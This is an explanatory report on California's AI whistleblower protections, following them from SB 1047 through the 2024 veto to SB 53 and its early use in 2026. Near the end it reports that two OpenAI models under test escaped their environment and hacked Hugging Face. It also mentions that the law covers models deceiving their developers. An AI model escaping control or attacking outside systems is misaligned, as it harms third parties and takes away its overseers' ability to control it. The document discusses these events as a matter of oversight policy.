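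This silence does not prove that business groups accepted the protections. Each main witness had about two minutes, and liability for a catastrophe could cost a company far more than a dispute with one employee. Also, in June the whistleblower clause added little to existing law, and in July the Chamber of Commerce was still studying amendments that Wiener had just accepted.

One opponent offered an alternative to relying on insiders, though he did not present it that way. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Judiciary Committee that the state should pay for research into better safety tests and publish them. Companies would then feel pressure to do well, and if they refused to take the tests, outsiders could run them. Public tests can show that a released model is dangerous, but outsiders cannot test an unreleased one, and a poor score would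 not reveal that managers had seen the same result months earlier and ignored it. The state would still need documents or a witness from inside the company to learn those facts.

The tests themselves would not have been a heavy burden either. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and took no position on the bill, told the June hearing that tests for hazardous capabilities took a matter of weeks. He put the cost at between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million, a small share of a $100 million training run. A company would have had little financial reason to skip the tests, but one racing a competitor might have been tempted to skip them to save those weeks. An employee on the testing team would have been well placed to notice if tests were skipped.

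OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, but CalMatters found that the large companies said little about the bill's whistleblower rules. OpenAI mainly argued, in an August letter from Kwon to Wiener, that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models. On whistleblowers, the company replied that its own policy already protected staff who raised concerns.

Such a policy can help, particularly if managers take it seriously. But the company writes it and can change it, and employees may be unable to enforce it in court. After the dispute over the company's exit agreements, its staff had reason to want protection that did not depend on their employer's goodwill.

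Anthropic was the only large developer to ask for changes to the whistleblower section itself. In a July letter to Wiener, the company accepted that whistleblower protections made sense but called the wording too broad. It wanted to protect reports of false statements about a company's safety and security protocol, or of failures to follow it. It argued that broader protections could encourage employees to leak intellectual property or disrupt the company over matters with little connection to catastrophic risk.

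The concern about disruption had some basis, since an employee of one developer could have reported another company's model. The concern about leaks was weaker, because the section protected reports only to two state offices, which had to remove confidential information before publishing a complaint. Anthropic's narrower version would also have removed the protection that existing law most clearly lacked. Under that version, an engineer whose company released a dangerous model after following an inadequate protocol exactly might have had nothing she could safely report.

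The Legislature did not adopt this limit. The final text protected reports about dangers that involved no violation of law, including dangers from models that were not covered. But legislators made several of the other changes Anthropic had requested, including removing the Frontier Model Division. In August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

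The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August. The Senate had approved an earlier version 32 to 1 in the spring, but had to vote again because the Assembly had changed the text. It agreed to the changes on 29 August, and the bill went to Newsom with the expanded whistleblower section intact.

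## The veto and what survived in SB 53

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a month after the Legislature passed it. In his veto message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) raised four objections to how the bill selected and regulated large AI models, but he did not mention whistleblowers. The veto still blocked the whistleblower protections, because a California governor can strike out individual spending items but must otherwise accept or reject a bill as a whole. The Legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but this would have been unusual, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*.

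### Newsom's objections and Section 22607

Newsom accepted much of Wiener's case but disagreed with the bill's design. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, wrote that companies must adopt safety protocols, and acknowledged that California might have to act without Congress.

Newsom asked whether the state should look at a system's actual risks instead of setting thresholds for cost and computing power. Section 22607 already did this in part. It would have let workers report a dangerous model of any size, but only if their employer was a developer of a covered model or one of that developer's contractors.

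Newsom's best-known argument was that the bill's thresholds, which covered only the largest models, could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of the testing rules, which would not have applied to small models, but a weaker one of the whistleblower rules, because reports might have alerted the state to dangers from models below the thresholds. However, the bill's faulty definition of critical harm made it unclear whether reports about small models would have been protected.

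Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in "high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. These objections hardly apply to Section 22607. A developer whose model only summarised emails would have had to post notices and run an anonymous reporting channel, which would have cost little compared with a $100 million training run. The ban on retaliation would have mattered only once someone had a violation or a grave danger to report.

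Finally, Newsom wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. He pointed to guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and to his own agencies' studies of threats to infrastructure. The veto worked against this aim, because AI companies hold much of the evidence about unreleased models, and Section 22607 would have let their staff give some of it to the state. An engineer's report may contain test results that researchers outside the company have never seen, though it can't replace systematic research.

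### Reactions to the veto

Senator Scott Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He said Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had not raised these points while there was time to amend it. He also said developers now faced "no binding restrictions", only promises that nobody could enforce.

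The sponsors were just as critical. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto a "dangerous gamble" with public safety, and Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice said the campaign would continue. Teri Olle, in Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), blamed the veto on the technology industry's influence and said 80% of voters nationally supported the bill. None of them discussed the whistleblower protections, which Wiener's office mentioned in one sentence in the background notes to its press release.

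In a statement on CalChamber's website, Jennifer Barrera, president of the California Chamber of Commerce, thanked Newsom and said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation". She asked for future rules to follow national standards and for better enforcement of existing law, since "many of the worst cases are already prohibited". Better enforcement would not have helped employees who report dangers that no law prohibits.

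### Wiener's second bill

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025. On 27 February he amended it to include SB 1047's whistleblower protections and its plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). He left out the testing, shutdown and audit rules that business groups had opposed.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for an 8 April hearing, describes a bill that protected every employee of a company that had spent at least $100 million on computing to train a model. Employees could report a "critical risk", meaning a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 100 people or of more than $1 billion in damage. They could also report false statements about how the company managed such risks. The committee's staff argued that most government bodies could not evaluate these models well without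 information from insiders. The committee had received no timely opposition.

Newsom had meanwhile appointed a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to produce the kind of analysis he had found missing from SB 1047. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) on 17 June and summed up their approach as "trust but verify", meaning that companies would disclose how they managed risks and others would check those disclosures.

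The working group's proposed checks included whistleblowers. According to San Francisco Public Press, the group valued them for "surfacing misconduct" and "identifying systemic risks", and advised that protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees would bring "stronger accountability benefits". Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, had welcomed the draft's whistleblower section and called such protections "light-touch" and "innovation-friendly". In *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative praised the group for stressing the importance of whistleblowers but said the final report's advice fell short of international best practice.

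Wiener has said he based SB 53 on the group's recommendations. That is true of the transparency rules he added in the summer, but the whistleblower protections were in the bill before the group published its first draft in March.

By July 2025, SB 53 had grown into a broader transparency bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, describes duties to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents, so employees would have violations of those duties to report as well as dangers. This version also protected outside organisations that helped a developer assess or manage catastrophic risk, along with their staff. An independent testing firm would have had clearer protection than under SB 1047, whose definition of a contractor came from construction law.

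### The September amendments

Legislators removed the protection for contractors in the first days of September. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis of the bill, for a hearing on 11 September, lists this among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns, along with ending mandatory audits and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

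The bill also no longer protected every employee who reported a danger, only "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

Legislators broadened the definition of catastrophic risk by lowering its threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. They also narrowed its coverage of cyberattacks. The July version had covered models that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, but the new one covered only attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight.

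Nobody has explained publicly who asked for the narrower whistleblower rules. Wiener told San Francisco Public Press he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. His staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group, and "technical assistance" from Anthropic, which supported the bill. Letters in the legislative file show that opponents had objected strongly to the earlier whistleblower provisions, which business groups had barely mentioned in 2024.

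The Senate agreed to the final text by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

### The two sets of protections compared

| | SB 1047, Section 22607 | SB 53, Labor Code Sections 1107 to 1107.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of covered models, and their contractors and subcontractors | Frontier developers: those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations |
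| Who has protection | All employees and officers, plus contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who work on the risk of critical harm | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents; others must rely on Section 1102.5 |
| What a worker may report | A breach of the bill's safety duties, or an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model | A breach of SB 53's transparency rules, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk |
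| Who may receive the report | Attorney General or Labor Commissioner | Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the worker, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate |
| Anonymous internal channel | Every developer; covers a breach of any law | Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million; covers breaches of SB 53 and catastrophic dangers |
| What a worker may ask a court for | A temporary or preliminary injunction; damages only under other laws | An injunction and legal fees, in a lawsuit under the new chapter; damages not spelled out |

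For the people it covers, SB 53 fixed several faults in Section 22607 of SB 1047. It protects a safety researcher who takes a warning to her manager, whereas SB 1047 banned retaliation only for reports to the state. She can sue under the new chapter even if the danger she reported involved no violation of the law. The burden of proof can then shift to the company, as it does under Section 1102.6, and the text on FindLaw requires the company to produce "clear and convincing evidence".

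The new chapter also avoids the conflict over smaller models. Its definition of catastrophic risk refers to a "foundation model", a general-purpose model trained on broad data, and sets no minimum size, so staff at a frontier developer can report a danger from one of its smaller models. However, a specialised model for designing viruses might not count as general-purpose, and Newsom had singled out specialised models in his veto message. He had also objected to thresholds based on computing power, but the law he signed uses 10^26 operations to decide which companies have duties.

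Section 22607 of SB 1047 would have protected an engineer who told the Attorney General that a new model gives workable instructions for crippling a power grid. LawAI points out that under SB 53, a cyberattack directed by a person does not count as a catastrophic risk, however large it is. The company could therefore fire the engineer for the report unless the model's release also broke the law, for instance because the company had departed from its published safety framework.

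Ana, who reported a skipped safety test, would be better protected. SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow their published frameworks, so skipping a test that the framework requires breaks state law, and Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports it. But only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have this duty. By LawAI's count, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to qualify in January 2026.

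### Too few workers and too high a bar

In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) objects that the chapter leaves out contractors, consultants, outside auditors, and employees whose work does not directly concern critical safety incidents. Two groups that had supported early drafts, the Signals Network and Oakland Privacy, told San Francisco Public Press that they regretted the change.

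The number of people who lost protection depends on how courts read "responsible for". LawAI notes that a broad reading could cover anyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might cover only the few people assigned to catastrophic risk. Employees deciding whether to speak up have to guess which reading courts will adopt.

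The threshold for what they may report is also high. The danger must come from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, while New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". An engineer can know that a model is dangerous without being able to estimate how many people it might kill.

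SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk before it has caused any harm, because the law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk." San Francisco Public Press misreads the law when it reports that SB 53 mostly protects people only after someone has been hurt. Most items on the list of critical safety incidents do require actual harm, but that list determines which employees are covered, not what they may report. When a reporter asked about this in November 2025, Wiener said, correctly, that he thought the law protected reports made "before or after" harm.

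Other criticisms are stronger. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin draws a comparison with the atomic tests in Nevada, which were lawful and still killed people. She also notes that the chapter does not mention back pay or compensatory damages. LawAI believes that a worker who suffered retaliation could recover damages, but no court has settled the point. The chapter also does not mention equity, which OpenAI used to pressure departing staff in 2024, though it does ban contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports.

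Gandhi, whose organisation also co-sponsored SB 53, defended the narrower design. He told San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had these protections, more of them might use them unfairly against companies, and that the sponsors took the companies' worries about trade secrets seriously. LawAI also sees an advantage in the narrower design, because employees who work on safety incidents are well placed to judge risks and their reports should be better informed.

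LawAI's argument is the stronger of the two. Limiting protection to safety staff is an odd way to guard trade secrets, since those employees probably know more secrets than most of their colleagues. The chapter also protects reports only to officials and certain people inside the company, not to the press. The companies have some reason to fear the cost of answering mistaken complaints, but the requirement of reasonable cause already excludes the weakest complaints.

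### What is known of its use by late 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and no official figures on its use exist yet. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised totals of disclosures from covered employees, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. The disclosures are exempt from the state's public records law, although officials may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, according to the text on Counsel Stack. A worker could have filed a complaint in January without the public knowing, so the lack of known complaints is weak evidence that workers aren't using the law.

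The closest thing to a test case for SB 53's whistleblower protections is a lawsuit that Devin Kim filed against xAI on 9 June 2026. Kim was an early member of the team that refined xAI's models after their initial training. According to *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a law firm's summary, xAI dismissed him in September 2025, days before he was due to present safety findings to its leaders. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that he now heads a think tank on AI safety. SB 53 was not in force when he lost his job, so he will probably have to rely on older law.

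His allegations still show why internal reports matter. SB 53 would now protect someone in his position only if that person's job included responsibility for critical safety incidents and the findings pointed to a catastrophic danger.

A more serious event followed in July, when two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed this itself. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not require the disclosure. The law counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone.

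An OpenAI safety researcher who had reported the escape to the Attorney General would have had an arguable claim to protection. The models had evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without supervision, and the definition of catastrophic risk covers both. She would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that such an escape could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. If she thought the cyberattack was itself a crime by the company, she could have relied on Section 1102.5 whatever her job.

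She would also have had to know about the escape, since whistleblower protections cannot help with a danger that nobody inside the company has noticed. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a November lawsuit against five AI companies, four advocacy groups allege that OpenAI did not discover it until days later.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. The changes that Constantin describes would not amend the whistleblower chapter, but they would help whistleblowers indirectly. Any employee can report a breach of SB 53 under Section 1102.5, and the new duties would expand what counts as a breach.

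On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that directed the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states that did not comply. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself; that would take Congress or a court. SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, when Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) published *Trust but Verify*, with advice on how California should carry out the law. They noted that New York and Illinois had already adopted similar frameworks. New York protects whistleblowers through its existing state law, which sets no minimum number of deaths.
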